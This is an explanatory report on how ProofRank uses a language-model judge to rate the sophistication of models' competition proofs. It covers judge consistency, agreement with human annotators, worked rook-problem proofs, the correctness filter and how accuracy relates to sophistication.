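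### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating per model assumes that the verdicts fit on one scale. That may not be true of sophistication, which combines three criteria with no fixed weights. Consider three solutions to the same problem, in the following order on each criterion:

| Criterion | Most sophisticated | Middle | Least sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | A | B | C |
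| Tool specialisation | B | C | A |
| Integration of ideas | C | A | B |

Suppose the judge chooses whichever solution leads on two of the three criteria. A beats B on ingenuity and integration, B beats C on ingenuity and tools, and C beats A on tools and integration. Each verdict is sensible, but together they form a cycle that no set of ratings can represent, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A.

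Given only these verdicts, the Bradley-Terry model would rate all three solutions equally and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. The ratings would stay equal even if the judge returned exactly the same verdicts a hundred times, so the judge would look indifferent despite having a definite preference in every pair.

Some systems do decide comparisons by majority. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) proposes a knockout in which several checkers each assess one aspect of two candidate answers, and the answer with more votes advances. With the three solutions above, whichever one sat out the first match would win. Comparing every pair stops the result from depending on the draw, but it still can't put A, B and C in order.

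A judge can use several criteria without producing cycles. If it scored each solution on each criterion and added the scores with fixed weights, every solution would have one total, and the totals would always form an order. ProofRank's prompt doesn't require this, so the judge could give more weight to tools in one comparison and to ingenuity in the next.

Judges do produce cycles in practice. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbot answers to general requests, then checked whether the verdicts on each set of three answers were consistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent in 21% to 23%, only slightly better than deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss, which would produce a cycle 25% of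 the time. Position bias caused some of the inconsistency, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced cycles on questions where changing the order of the answers did not change its preferences.

Most of these inconsistencies disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over many questions. They found no cycles among the 20 chatbots' overall results when each pair was shown in both orders, and only a few when each pair was shown in a single random order. Smaller departures from a single scale remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o overall, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72% of the time. Errors of that size wouldn't matter much on ProofRank's conciseness scale, but they matter more when the two extremes are only 65% to 35% apart.

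Xu and colleagues still recommend comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley-Terry model, as ProofRank does. Their ranking of chatbots had a 96.4% correlation with one based on human votes, slightly higher than the 95.0% for a ranking that compared each chatbot with one fixed opponent. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore be a useful summary even when its assumption isn't exactly true.

Better instructions may not prevent cycles. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a checklist reduced cycles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing it to call ties increased them. ProofRank's judge explains its reasoning and can call ties. *ELSPR* (2025) reports limited improvement from rewriting prompts, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles a pervasive problem when language models compare texts. None of this research is about sophistication. A newer judge might be more consistent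 than GPT-4-Turbo, but using criteria that often favour different solutions could make it less consistent.

### Noise and the narrow range

Random mistakes also make models look more alike. Suppose that a perfectly reliable judge would prefer one model's solutions with probability p, and that a real judge reverses a fraction f of the verdicts at random. The preference that appears in the results is:

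observed preference = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

ProofRank's judge had an agreement score of 85.3% with human annotators. If the remaining 14.7% were all random reversals, a true preference of 71% for one model would appear as 0.71 × 0.853 + 0.29 × 0.147, or about 65%. The first term counts correct verdicts for the favoured model, and the second counts verdicts that should have gone to its rival. This noise would have shrunk a range of about 350 rating points to the 242 that Petrov and colleagues report.

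Collecting more verdicts wouldn't undo this. It would narrow the interval around 65%, but the answer would still be 65%.

The 14.7% is only an illustration, because disagreement isn't the same as random error. The human verdicts also contain mistakes, and some disagreements involve a tie on one side. The judge may be consistently wrong, which could exaggerate a difference instead of hiding it. Reversals are probably more common when two solutions are close, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* found for chatbot answers, so the formula would overstate how much they obscure clear differences.

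Still, for a true preference of 90% to appear as 65%, the judge would have to reverse about 31% of its verdicts at random, which is hard to reconcile with 85.3% agreement. Noise could plausibly make a modest difference between models look small, but it is unlikely to do the same to an enormous one.

The simplest explanation for the narrow range is that the models really write similarly sophisticated solutions. They all answer the same competition problems, many of which have only a few workable approaches, and they are all told to use only well-known results. The comparison also leaves out any problem that one of the two models failed to solve, which may exclude some that required an unusual idea.

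But differences between the models could also cancel out. One might use more advanced tools than another in geometry and simpler ones in number theory, or rely on specialised theorems where another relies on ingenuity. Frequent ties would also bring the ratings closer together. A 65% preference could mean that the judge saw no difference in many pairs and favoured one model more consistently in the rest.

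The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the individual verdicts could. Counting the ties would show how much they contribute, and repeating a sample of comparisons would show how often the judge's verdict changes. If it rarely changes, and the judge's preferences depend on the subject or the type of difficulty, the narrow range comes partly from averaging and the models differ more than their ratings suggest.

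## Whether judges agree with people

The judge's verdicts are informative about the proofs only if people who read the same pairs mostly reach the same verdicts. Petrov and colleagues checked this with a small study in which three of the ProofRank authors and one outsider, Nikolay Drenchev, compared pairs of solutions. Drenchev has olympiad-level experience and took no part in developing the benchmark, though he had worked with three members of the team on *The Open Proof Corpus*.

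### The human study

For each quality, the four annotators made 112 judgments, 90 by the authors and 22 by Drenchev. Two authors judged the same pair in 40 cases, and an author also judged each of Drenchev's 22 pairs, so the study compares people with one another as well as with the judge.

The agreement score for a pair is 100% if both verdicts favour the same solution or both are ties, 50% if only one is a tie, and 0% if they are opposite. On cognitive simplicity, the authors agreed with one another 80.1% of the time and with Drenchev 81.8% of the time. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the authors' 90 judgments 85.3% of the time. (The people and the judge all picked the *more* sophisticated solution, but reversing the scale doesn't change the agreement.)

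These samples are small, so the last column below gives approximate 95% ranges. They come from the Wilson formula, a standard way to estimate the error in a percentage, which treats each comparison as a separate success or failure.

| Comparison on cognitive simplicity | Sample | Agreement | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author with author | 40 pairs | 80.1% | 65% to 90% |
| Drenchev with author | 22 pairs | 81.8% | 61% to 93% |
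| Judge with author | 90 judgments | 85.3% | 77% to 91% |

The judge's range may be too narrow. Petrov and colleagues don't state how many different pairs the 90 judgments cover. If the 40 pairs with two verdicts account for 80 of the judgments, there were only about 50 pairs, and the range widens to roughly 73% to 93%.

Even so, the judge clearly did better than guessing. The figures don't show that it did better than a person, although 85.3% is higher than either human figure. The ranges overlap almost completely, and people can agree with a judge more than with one another because each of them makes occasional mistakes. If each annotator independently departs from a shared view on 11% of pairs, two annotators will agree about 80% of the time, while a judge that always follows the shared view will agree with each of them 89% of the time.

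Petrov and colleagues suggest another reason, that many of the pairs with two human verdicts contained similar solutions and so were hard for people to separate. If so, the judge's test included easier pairs than the human one. A fairer comparison would use only the pairs that two people judged.

Ties also complicate the score. A judge that called every pair a tie would get 50% wherever the annotator had a preference and 100% wherever the annotator also called a tie. If annotators called ties on 30% of pairs, this useless judge would score 65%. Petrov and colleagues don't report how often anyone called a tie, so it is hard to know how far above that baseline 85.3% is. Drenchev's 81.8%, or 18 points out of 22, is similarly ambiguous. It could mean 18 matching verdicts and four opposite ones, or 14 matching verdicts and eight pairs where only one person called a tie. The second result would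 be much less worrying because it would include no opposite verdicts.

The 85.3% may also be slightly too high. Petrov and colleagues refined their prompts through repeated validation experiments, and they don't mention setting aside any annotations for a final test. If they chose this prompt partly because it matched these 90 judgments, it would probably match new ones less well.

The three authors had discussed the project together, so they may have shared a private understanding of its terms. That seems to have happened with elegance, where agreement was 89.0% among the authors but 72.7% with Drenchev. Agreement on cognitive simplicity did not drop in this way, but with 22 pairs the study could easily have missed a drop of ten points.

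### The rook problem

Petrov and colleagues publish eight of the annotated pairs in full. Two of them concern the rook problem, which asks for the largest number of rooks that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 board if none may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction, so it attacks four only if there is a rook on every side. Every rook must therefore be the first or last in its row or column. Filling the border with 8096 rooks satisfies this. The difficult part is showing that no arrangement has more.

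Gemini 3 Flash did this by counting row ends (the first and last rooks in each row) and column ends (the same for each column). Every rook is a row end, a column end or both, so the number of rooks equals the row ends plus the column ends, minus the rooks that are both. There are at most 2 × 2025 column ends. Every rook in the highest occupied row is a column end because no rook is above it, and every rook in the lowest occupied row is one because no rook is below it. Subtracting the rooks that are both therefore cancels the row ends in those two rows, leaving row ends in at most 2023 other rows. The total is at most 2 × 2023 + 2 × 2025 = 8096.

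In Step-3.5-Flash's proof, each interior rook forces a different border cell to stay empty, so the total is at most 8096. If an interior rook is the first in its row, the border cell at that end of the row must be empty, and the same argument works in the other three directions. Two interior rooks can't force the same cell to stay empty, because a row has only one first rook.

Both annotators called Gemini's proof more complex, even though it is shorter than Step's (526 words against 653). Neither proof uses an advanced theorem, so the difference must lie in ingenuity or in integration. The reader of Gemini's proof has to combine two overlapping counts with a separate observation about the outermost rows, while Step's proof needs only one matching between rooks and cells. Petrov and colleagues also mention the extra bookkeeping in Gemini's proof, but the annotators were supposed to ignore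 bookkeeping when judging complexity. The annotators also found Gemini's proof more computationally demanding, which may have influenced their judgment of its complexity.

They disagreed about the other pair. GLM-5 used the same border argument as Step-3.5-Flash but wrote it more formally. It named the sets of interior rooks and border cells, defined a function that sends each interior rook to an empty border cell, and checked in three cases that no two rooks go to the same cell.

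GPT-5.4 counted attacks instead. Suppose there are m rooks in r occupied rows and c occupied columns. A row with k rooks has k − 1 neighbouring pairs, and the two rooks in each pair attack each other, so the row contains 2(k − 1) attacks. Adding up all the rows gives 2(m − r), and adding up all the columns gives 2(m − c). A rook's "defect", 3 minus the number of rooks it attacks, is never negative in an allowed arrangement. Over the whole board:

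total defect = 3m − 2(m − r) − 2(m − c) = 2r + 2c − m

Each rook in the highest occupied row attacks at most one rook in its column, so its defect is at least 2 minus its attacks along the row. The total defect of the k rooks in that row is therefore at least 2k − 2(k − 1) = 2. If only one row is occupied, there are at most 2025 rooks. Otherwise, the lowest occupied row contributes at least another 2, so the total defect is at least 4, which gives m ≤ 2r + 2c − 4 ≤ 8096.

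Petrov and colleagues attribute the annotators' split to the reader's background. Someone who finds formal definitions demanding may struggle more with GLM-5's proof. GPT-5.4's proof is shorter, but the reader has to keep track of an abstract quantity and see why the outermost rows must contribute to it.

That is plausible, but the two pairs are more alike than this explanation suggests. In each pair, one proof uses a count that relies on the highest and lowest rows, and the other matches interior rooks with border cells. Both annotators chose the counting proof in the first pair, but only one did in the second. The defect GPT-5.4 uses is, if anything, less obvious than the row ends Gemini uses, so the biggest change that could favour the matching argument is GLM-5's formal style. The annotator who chose GLM-5's proof may therefore have been reacting to how it was written, although the instructions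 excluded dense notation unless it reflected different ideas.

The two annotators chose different solutions in this pair, so any judge would average 50% agreement with them. Choosing either solution matches one annotator and contradicts the other, and a tie counts as 50% agreement with each.

The judge can also rate two solutions differently when people rate them the same. Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4 solved a problem about an 11-sided polygon in almost the same way, and both annotators called a tie on computational load. The judge rated Qwen3.5's solution as more demanding, probably because it set out the calculations at greater length in numbered steps. Petrov and colleagues expect such small discrepancies to average out over hundreds of comparisons. They should average out if they are random, but not if a model habitually writes in a style that leads the judge to overrate difficulty.

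### Agreement on a definition

The most important limit of the study is that the people and the judge received the same definition, with the same three criteria. The annotators' instructions on sophistication end with a line that reads like part of a prompt, "Output exactly one number and nothing else".

Agreement under these conditions shows that the definition is clear enough for different readers to apply similarly, but not that it captures what mathematicians mean when they call a proof deep or sophisticated. If the instructions had defined sophistication as the number of named theorems in a solution, the judge and the annotators would probably have agreed almost perfectly, but their ratings would not have measured depth.

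However, a shared definition doesn't guarantee agreement. The annotators also had a written definition of verbosity, but they agreed on which solution was more verbose only 58.2% of the time. On the problem about the divisors of 2k³, for example, one chose GLM-5's solution because it kept restating and renaming things, while the other chose Gemini 3.1 Pro's because of its filler sentences. The agreement of about 80% on sophistication therefore suggests that such readers can recognise the three criteria in a solution and often weigh them similarly, even though the instructions give no weights.

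The annotators were also a narrow group. All four were comfortable with olympiad mathematics, and none took part as a teacher or a school student. A theorem that every olympiad contestant knows may seem routine to the annotators but highly specialised to almost everyone else.

A stronger test would ask mathematicians which proof in each of the same pairs is deeper, without giving them a definition. If their choices still matched the judge's, that would be some evidence that the three criteria describe an idea mathematicians already have. The mathematicians' ratings collected by Inglis and Aberdein suggest the match would be weaker, because ingenuity and difficulty were largely separate in those ratings.

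### How hard a problem looks

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on problems instead of solutions, and they did leave the key word, "difficult", undefined. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, they gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two problems at a time and asked them to choose the more difficult one without solving either. As in ProofRank, they used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into ratings.

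The largest test used 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a collection of competition problems with difficulty labels from 1 to 10. Each model made 33,768 comparisons. The correlation between the resulting ratings and the labels was 0.80 for o3 and 0.82 for Gemini. Ballon and colleagues call these human labels, but only some came from expert ratings of the competitions on a problem-solving forum. GPT-4o assigned the rest, using the forum's ratings as examples, so some of the agreement may be between one language model and another.

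The results were much weaker when Ballon and colleagues compared the ratings with what people could solve. For the 34 mathematics questions from the 2024 JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, they measured difficulty by how many candidates got each question wrong, with half credit for partly correct answers. The correlation was 0.24 for o3 and 0.44 for Gemini. With so few questions, the first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On 787 reading-comprehension questions, the correlations with test-takers' results were 0.48 and 0.53.

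One of the exam questions looks easy, but only 13% of candidates answered it correctly. A student taking a true-or-false quiz knows some answers and guesses the rest, and one-sixth of the student's correct answers are guesses. Candidates had to find the share of answers the student knows, which takes two lines of algebra. If the share is k, half of the remaining 1 − k are correct guesses, so (1 − k)/(1 + k) = 1/6 and k = 5/7.

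Part of the gap between the two mathematics results may come from the choice of problems. Omni-Math ranges from easy exercises to very hard olympiad problems, while questions in a single exam are closer in difficulty and harder to rank. But the results also suggest that language models are better at predicting which problems people will call difficult than which problems people will fail to solve.

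ProofRank's human study compares the judge's opinions only with other people's opinions. It doesn't test how well readers understand the proofs. Researchers could do that by giving students one of two proofs and measuring how long they take to understand it, or how many can explain the main step afterwards. A solution that both the judge and the annotators call conceptually simple might still be hard to follow.

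### Formal proofs and research proposals

Other studies have compared judges with decisions that experts made for their own purposes. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) used the review process of Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written in Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathlib's reviewers often send back contributions that Lean accepts, for example because they duplicate an existing result or would be hard to reuse.

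Caldwell collected 218 definitions and theorems that had changed significantly between their first version and the one Mathlib accepted. A judge scored each version separately from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as clear structure and good use of the existing library, without knowing that another version existed. The judge could search the library as it stood at the time. Caldwell counted a success if the accepted version had the higher total.

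Six judges had success rates ranging from 63.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (95% range 56% to 72%) to 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 (74% to 88%). Guessing would give 50%. In one case, the first version laboriously proved something that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the argument with a one-line reference. Every judge rated the first version lower on every run.

This is better evidence than ProofRank's in one respect, because the reviewers weren't filling in a questionnaire based on the judge's criteria, although Caldwell did base the criteria on Mathlib's reviewing standards. Caldwell tuned the criteria on 123 pairs and tested the judge on a separate set of 218. But Sonnet 5 had selected the pairs by looking for significant differences between versions, which may have given it an advantage when it later judged them.

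Running the same judge again also reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. A judge with a 63.5% chance of picking the accepted version each time, regardless of the pair, would reverse 46% of its verdicts, so the least stable judges may have slightly favored better code overall without judging individual pairs consistently. ProofRank's human study doesn't include a repeat of this kind.

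Judges did worst on a task further from mathematics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. To make the human verdicts more reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the final 92 pairs include only those where they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the final verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on 92 pairs.

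A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures but wouldn't necessarily close the gap between them.

### Why the results differ

These results are easier to compare as the share of pairs on which the judge and the people made the same choice. The shares below for the problem-difficulty experiment are estimates from Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order.

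| Test | What the judge had to match | Judge's agreement | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofRank | Annotators' verdicts on sophistication | 85% | 80% to 82% |
| Ballon and colleagues, Omni-Math | Difficulty labels | About 80% | Not reported |
| Ballon and colleagues, JEE | Exam results | 55% to 60% | Does not apply |
| ProofJudge | Mathlib's choice of version | 64% to 81% | Not reported |
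| *TASTE* | Researchers' preferences | 60% | 77% (estimate) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because ProofRank gives half credit when only one side calls a tie, but the differences are too large to come from scoring alone.

How well a judge agrees with people seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model. The choice of model matters within a single task, as the 17-point range in ProofJudge shows. But Fable 5, a much more capable model than GPT-OSS-120B, did far worse on research proposals than GPT-OSS-120B did on sophistication.

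A more likely explanation is that some texts contain more of what a judge needs to assess them than others. A solution contains its own theorems, constructions and links between ideas, so a judge can point to the features that make it sophisticated. The quality of a contribution to Mathlib depends partly on what else the library contains, which is why Caldwell let the judges search it. The value of a research proposal depends on whether the experiment would work and whether anyone would learn from the result, which a judge can't determine by reading the proposal.

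Clear criteria probably help too, but they aren't essential. Ballon and colleagues gave no definition of difficulty and still found close agreement on Omni-Math, where many differences were large. ProofRank's pairs are harder to tell apart because each contains two correct solutions to the same problem, often by similar methods. Without the shared definition, agreement on them might fall well below 85%.

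Recent judges can agree closely with people about mathematical text when the question has something close to a right answer. *Lean Finder V2* (2026), which describes a Mathlib search tool, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 810 search queries. Each judge chose which of five formal statements best matched a query, and both agreed with a person's choice more than 91% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But relevance to a search is a much narrower question than sophistication. None of these studies compares a newer judge with people on sophistication, so the 85.3% applies only to GPT-OSS-120B, a model from 2025.

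## How sophistication relates to correctness

ProofRank's judge doesn't assess correctness, so a correctness filter selects the solutions it is given. A model's accuracy is the share of the 382 problems on which its solution passes this filter. Among solutions that pass, those from more accurate models aren't noticeably more sophisticated. More accurate models appear to write more sophisticated proofs when failed solutions are included, but mostly because failed attempts tend to look simple.

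### How the filter works

GPT-OSS-120B carries out both stages of the filter. In the first, it compares the final answer with the known one, ignoring the reasoning. Equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer, and a partly right answer counts as wrong.

It then checks whether the solution explains every step. Small slips and skipped steps that need little work are acceptable. A solution fails if it calls a hard step trivial, leaves out heavy algebra, extends a pattern without proving it, or cites an obscure theorem.

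Neither stage directly tests whether the reasoning is valid, and the instructions for the completeness check rule out verifying the proof's overall correctness. The assumption is that a fully explained argument with the right answer is probably sound. That is reasonable when the answer is hard to reach by accident, such as 8096, but less safe when it is 1/2, as in a problem about a runner on a circle.

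To test the filter, Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the proofs in 200 random solutions were correct. The filter gave the same verdict on 183 of them, or 91.5%. The answer check alone would have matched GPT-5.4 on 73% and the completeness check alone on 88%, so both stages help. The team then read the 17 solutions where the verdicts differed and sided with the filter on four, bringing its total to 187 correct verdicts out of 200, or 93.5%. A small model that the *Open Proof Corpus* team had trained to check proofs scored 71.5% on the same solutions.

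The 93.5% accuracy may be too high, because the team read only the disputed solutions. If GPT-5.4 and the filter both accepted a flawed proof, the team counted that as a success. Nine shared mistakes among the 183 agreements would lower the accuracy to 89%. The team kept the weaker checker mainly because using GPT-5.4 for the whole benchmark would have cost about $4,800.

### Flawed proofs that judges accept

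Language models make the same mistakes as one another when they check proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected five models' solutions to 272 university-level problems. They had 48 experts, and then seven language models, mark the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9.

| Marker | Proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
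| Human experts | 67.7% | Does not apply |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

A "flawed" proof here is one that the experts failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed about three-quarters of these, apparently because it mistook coherent writing for correct reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 passed flawed proofs amounting to 12.8% of all proofs and rejected good ones amounting to 8.3%. These errors partly cancel, so its overall pass rate is only 4.5 points above the experts'.

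In one case, all seven judges missed the same circular argument. The problem concerned the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational, and maps φ from these numbers to themselves that preserve addition and multiplication. One step was to show that φ leaves every rational number unchanged. A correct proof can start from φ(1) = 1, add 1 to itself to get φ(n) = n for whole numbers, and then get fractions by division. The model's proof instead assumed φ(q) = q for rational q, which is what it was meant to prove. The expert gave it half marks, while judges including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it full marks.

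ProofRank's filter has an advantage over these judges because it can reject any solution with the wrong final answer. But a detailed solution with the right answer and a circular step could get through both stages. The judges in the study all date from 2025, when GPT-OSS-120B was released, or earlier, so the results are better evidence about ProofRank's checker than about the best models now available.

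The errors also varied by subject. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges overmarked most in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, some judges gave lower marks than the experts, who accepted solutions that left out routine steps. If ProofRank's filter errs in similar ways, it may admit more flawed proofs in combinatorics, such as for the rook problem, than in other subjects.

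### What a missing step does to a rating

In ten of its 13 known errors, the filter accepted a solution that left out an important step. In the other three, it rejected a good solution. In two of those, the checker required a fuller explanation of why a repeated argument still applied, and in the third, the problem itself contained a confusing mistake.

A missing step matters for sophistication because solvers often leave out the difficult step. Suppose a model had shortened Gemini 3 Flash's proof of the rook problem to this: "Every rook is a row end or a column end. There are at most 2 × 2025 of each, which makes 8100, but the four corners count twice, so the maximum is 8096."

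The shortened proof's answer is right, and the corners do count twice when rooks fill the border, but the argument doesn't rule out a better arrangement with empty corners. Gemini's complete proof rules this out by considering the highest and lowest occupied rows, which is probably its least obvious idea. Because the judge isn't allowed to fill gaps, it would assess only two easy counts and a subtraction, and could fairly rate the shortened proof as less sophisticated than the complete one.

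The effect can also go the other way, if a solution covers its gap by naming a deep theorem.

The filter admitted ten incomplete proofs in a sample of 200 solutions. Because it rejects many solutions, incomplete proofs make up more than 5% of those it admits. The 13 models' average accuracy is 54%, so if the sample was typical, the filter admitted about 108 of the 200, and roughly 9% of those were incomplete. Each comparison involves two admitted solutions, so about one in six would include at least one incomplete proof. Petrov and colleagues expect the effect on their main results to be limited, partly because most of the incomplete solutions used an approach that could have worked. That is a good reason to think these solutions gave the judge the right general method, but they may still have lacked the hardest part. The ranking would suffer most if some models skipped hard steps much more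 often than others.

### The ranking with and without the filter

Petrov and colleagues also ranked the models using a weaker filter and no filter. The "right answer" column below includes solutions with the right answer even if the justification is incomplete. The last column includes every solution. All three columns give cognitive simplicity ratings, so a *higher* number means *less* sophisticated solutions. Accuracy is always the share of solutions that pass the full filter.

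| Model | Accuracy | Correct and complete | Right answer | All solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1256 | 1139 | 1066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1338 | 1244 | 1172 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1306 | 1213 | 1167 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 1096 | 1028 | 986 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 1169 | 1116 | 1069 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 1098 | 1084 | 1094 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 1182 | 1213 | 1273 |
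| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1266 | 1303 | 1343 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 1098 | 1091 | 1099 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1145 | 1184 | 1287 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 1184 | 1325 | 1362 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 1247 | 1309 | 1298 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.3% | 1215 | 1352 | 1385 |

Without the filter, the scores of the five most accurate models all fall by at least 100 points, so their solutions look more sophisticated. The scores of six of the other eight models rise by at least 50 points.

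Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It ranks the models once by accuracy and once by rating, then takes the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

With n = 13 models, n³ − n is 2184. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlations below are calculated from the ratings and accuracies above and don't appear in the ProofRank paper.

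| Solutions compared | Sum of d² | Accuracy and cognitive simplicity | Accuracy and sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 284.5 | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Right answer | 557.5 | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| All solutions | 644 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

More accurate models' solutions look much more sophisticated when all solutions are compared, but if anything slightly less sophisticated when only correct, complete proofs are included. Excluding incomplete proofs makes a large difference to this comparison even when every solution has the right answer.

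### Why failed attempts change the order

GPT-5.6 Sol solves 93.4% of the problems, so turning off the filter adds only about 25 of its solutions. Yet its cognitive simplicity rating falls by 190 points. Ratings are relative, and turning off the filter also adds hundreds of failed attempts by other models. Petrov and colleagues suggest that Sol's rating drops because the judge compares its correct solutions with many wrong ones that may be very simple.

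Step-3.5-Flash's rating moves in the opposite direction, rising by 142 points when its solutions to the about 251 problems it fails are included. Only 39 of those points come from solutions with the right answer but an incomplete justification, and the rest come from solutions with wrong answers. The team read some of the solutions with wrong answers and found that they often gave high-level arguments that didn't work. A general argument has few specialised tools or linked ideas for the judge to point to.

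Including incorrect solutions therefore reverses which model's solutions the judge tends to find simpler. According to the ratings, it would find Sol's solution simpler than Step's in 57% of comparisons between correct proofs, but in only 37% when all solutions are included.

A small calculation shows how this could happen even if correct proofs were all equally sophisticated. Suppose two models have accuracies a and b. When one solution is correct and the other isn't, the judge finds the failed one simpler a fraction s of the time. In every other case, it chooses at random. Then:

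chance that the second model's solution seems simpler = 1/2 + (s − 1/2)(a − b)

If a is Sol's accuracy, b is Step's, and s = 0.7, the chance is 62%. The second model looks less sophisticated only because it fails more often. If the two models were equally accurate, the second term would be zero and the failures would cancel out. An unfiltered sophistication ranking therefore partly measures accuracy.

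The choice of problems may contribute too. Without the filter, the judge also compares solutions to hard problems that only the stronger model solved. Some of those problems may have needed a sophisticated idea, so the stronger model may look more sophisticated partly because it found that idea, and not only because the other model wrote something vague. The ratings can't separate these two effects.

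### What 13 models can establish

With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise. Fisher's method, a standard approximation, gives the following 95% ranges for the correlation between accuracy and sophistication:

| Solutions compared | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | −0.22 | −0.69 to +0.38 |
| Right answer | +0.53 | −0.03 to +0.84 |
| All solutions | +0.77 | +0.38 to +0.93 |

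Only the last range clearly excludes zero. For correct and complete proofs, the data are compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship, a modest positive one, or none. The ranges also treat the models as independent, although OpenAI and Google each made three of them and DeepSeek made two. Models from the same company may write proofs in a similar style, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

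The correlation of −0.22 between accuracy and sophistication also depends heavily on which models are included. The three most accurate models all write fairly simple proofs. Among the other ten, whose accuracy goes up to about 70%, the correlation is about +0.6, so the better models tend to write more sophisticated proofs. There is no good reason to leave out the top three, but the overall correlation doesn't show this trend among the rest.

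Petrov and colleagues also rated two weak models that they left out of the main ranking because so few of their solutions passed the filter. One, Qwen3-8B, solved only 8.1% of the problems but has a cognitive simplicity rating of 1324, almost as high as GPT-5.4's. Including both models brings the correlation very close to zero. The sophistication of a model's correct proofs therefore seems to give little indication of how often it is correct.

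The change across the three rankings is stronger evidence than any single correlation, because all three use the same models, problems and judge. Removing the filter clearly makes accurate models look more sophisticated, though the size of the effect would probably differ with another set of models.

The filter could also distort the main ranking in another way. Weaker models pass it mostly on easier problems, so their ratings are based on a different set of problems from the stronger models' ratings. Comparing two models only on problems where both succeeded removes much of this difference. Petrov and colleagues also recalculated the ratings using only the 131 problems that at least nine of the 13 models solved. The rankings changed little. Cognitive simplicity had the lowest rank correlation between the new and original orders of the five measures, at 0.956.

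This makes it unlikely that the order comes from weaker models solving easier problems. However, some of the agreement was inevitable, because the smaller set probably supplied most of the original comparisons. A problem that nine models solve provides 36 pairs, while one that five models solve provides 10. The check also leaves out the hardest problems, which are the most likely to need an unusual idea.

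### Is the more sophisticated proof likelier to be right?

Neither the correlations nor the filtered ranking can tell a reader whether to trust the more sophisticated of two conflicting solutions. The correlations compare models, not individual proofs. The filtered ranking can't help even in principle, because it only compares solutions that have passed as correct.

An invented example shows how the two questions can have opposite answers. Two models each make 100 attempts:

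| Model | Sophisticated attempts | Simple attempts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 of 80 right (85%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 87% |
| B | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) | 38% |

Overall, 74 of the 100 sophisticated attempts are right, compared with 51 of the 100 simple ones, because Model A is both more accurate and more often sophisticated. But within each model, the simple attempts are more likely to be right. Sophistication is therefore a useful clue only when the reader doesn't know which model wrote which solution. If both solutions come from the same model, the simple one is the better choice.

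The evidence on individual proofs is mixed. ProofRank's failed attempts often look simple, which suggests that sophistication may be a weak sign of correctness. But Gonzalez and colleagues describe failures that look sophisticated. Models often got past the hard part of a university-level proof by citing an advanced theorem without justifying the step. Experts took off up to three-quarters of the marks for such gaps.

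These findings may differ because models in ProofRank are told to use only well-known results, while models solving university problems have more advanced theorems to cite. Gonzalez and colleagues give examples of the pattern but don't count how often it happens, so it is unclear which kind of failure is more common.

A stricter marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation hardly changed how GPT-5.2 Pro marked. Its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the ordinary scheme and 0.67 under the stricter one. A judge that gives credit for an impressive theorem may therefore keep doing so even when instructed not to.

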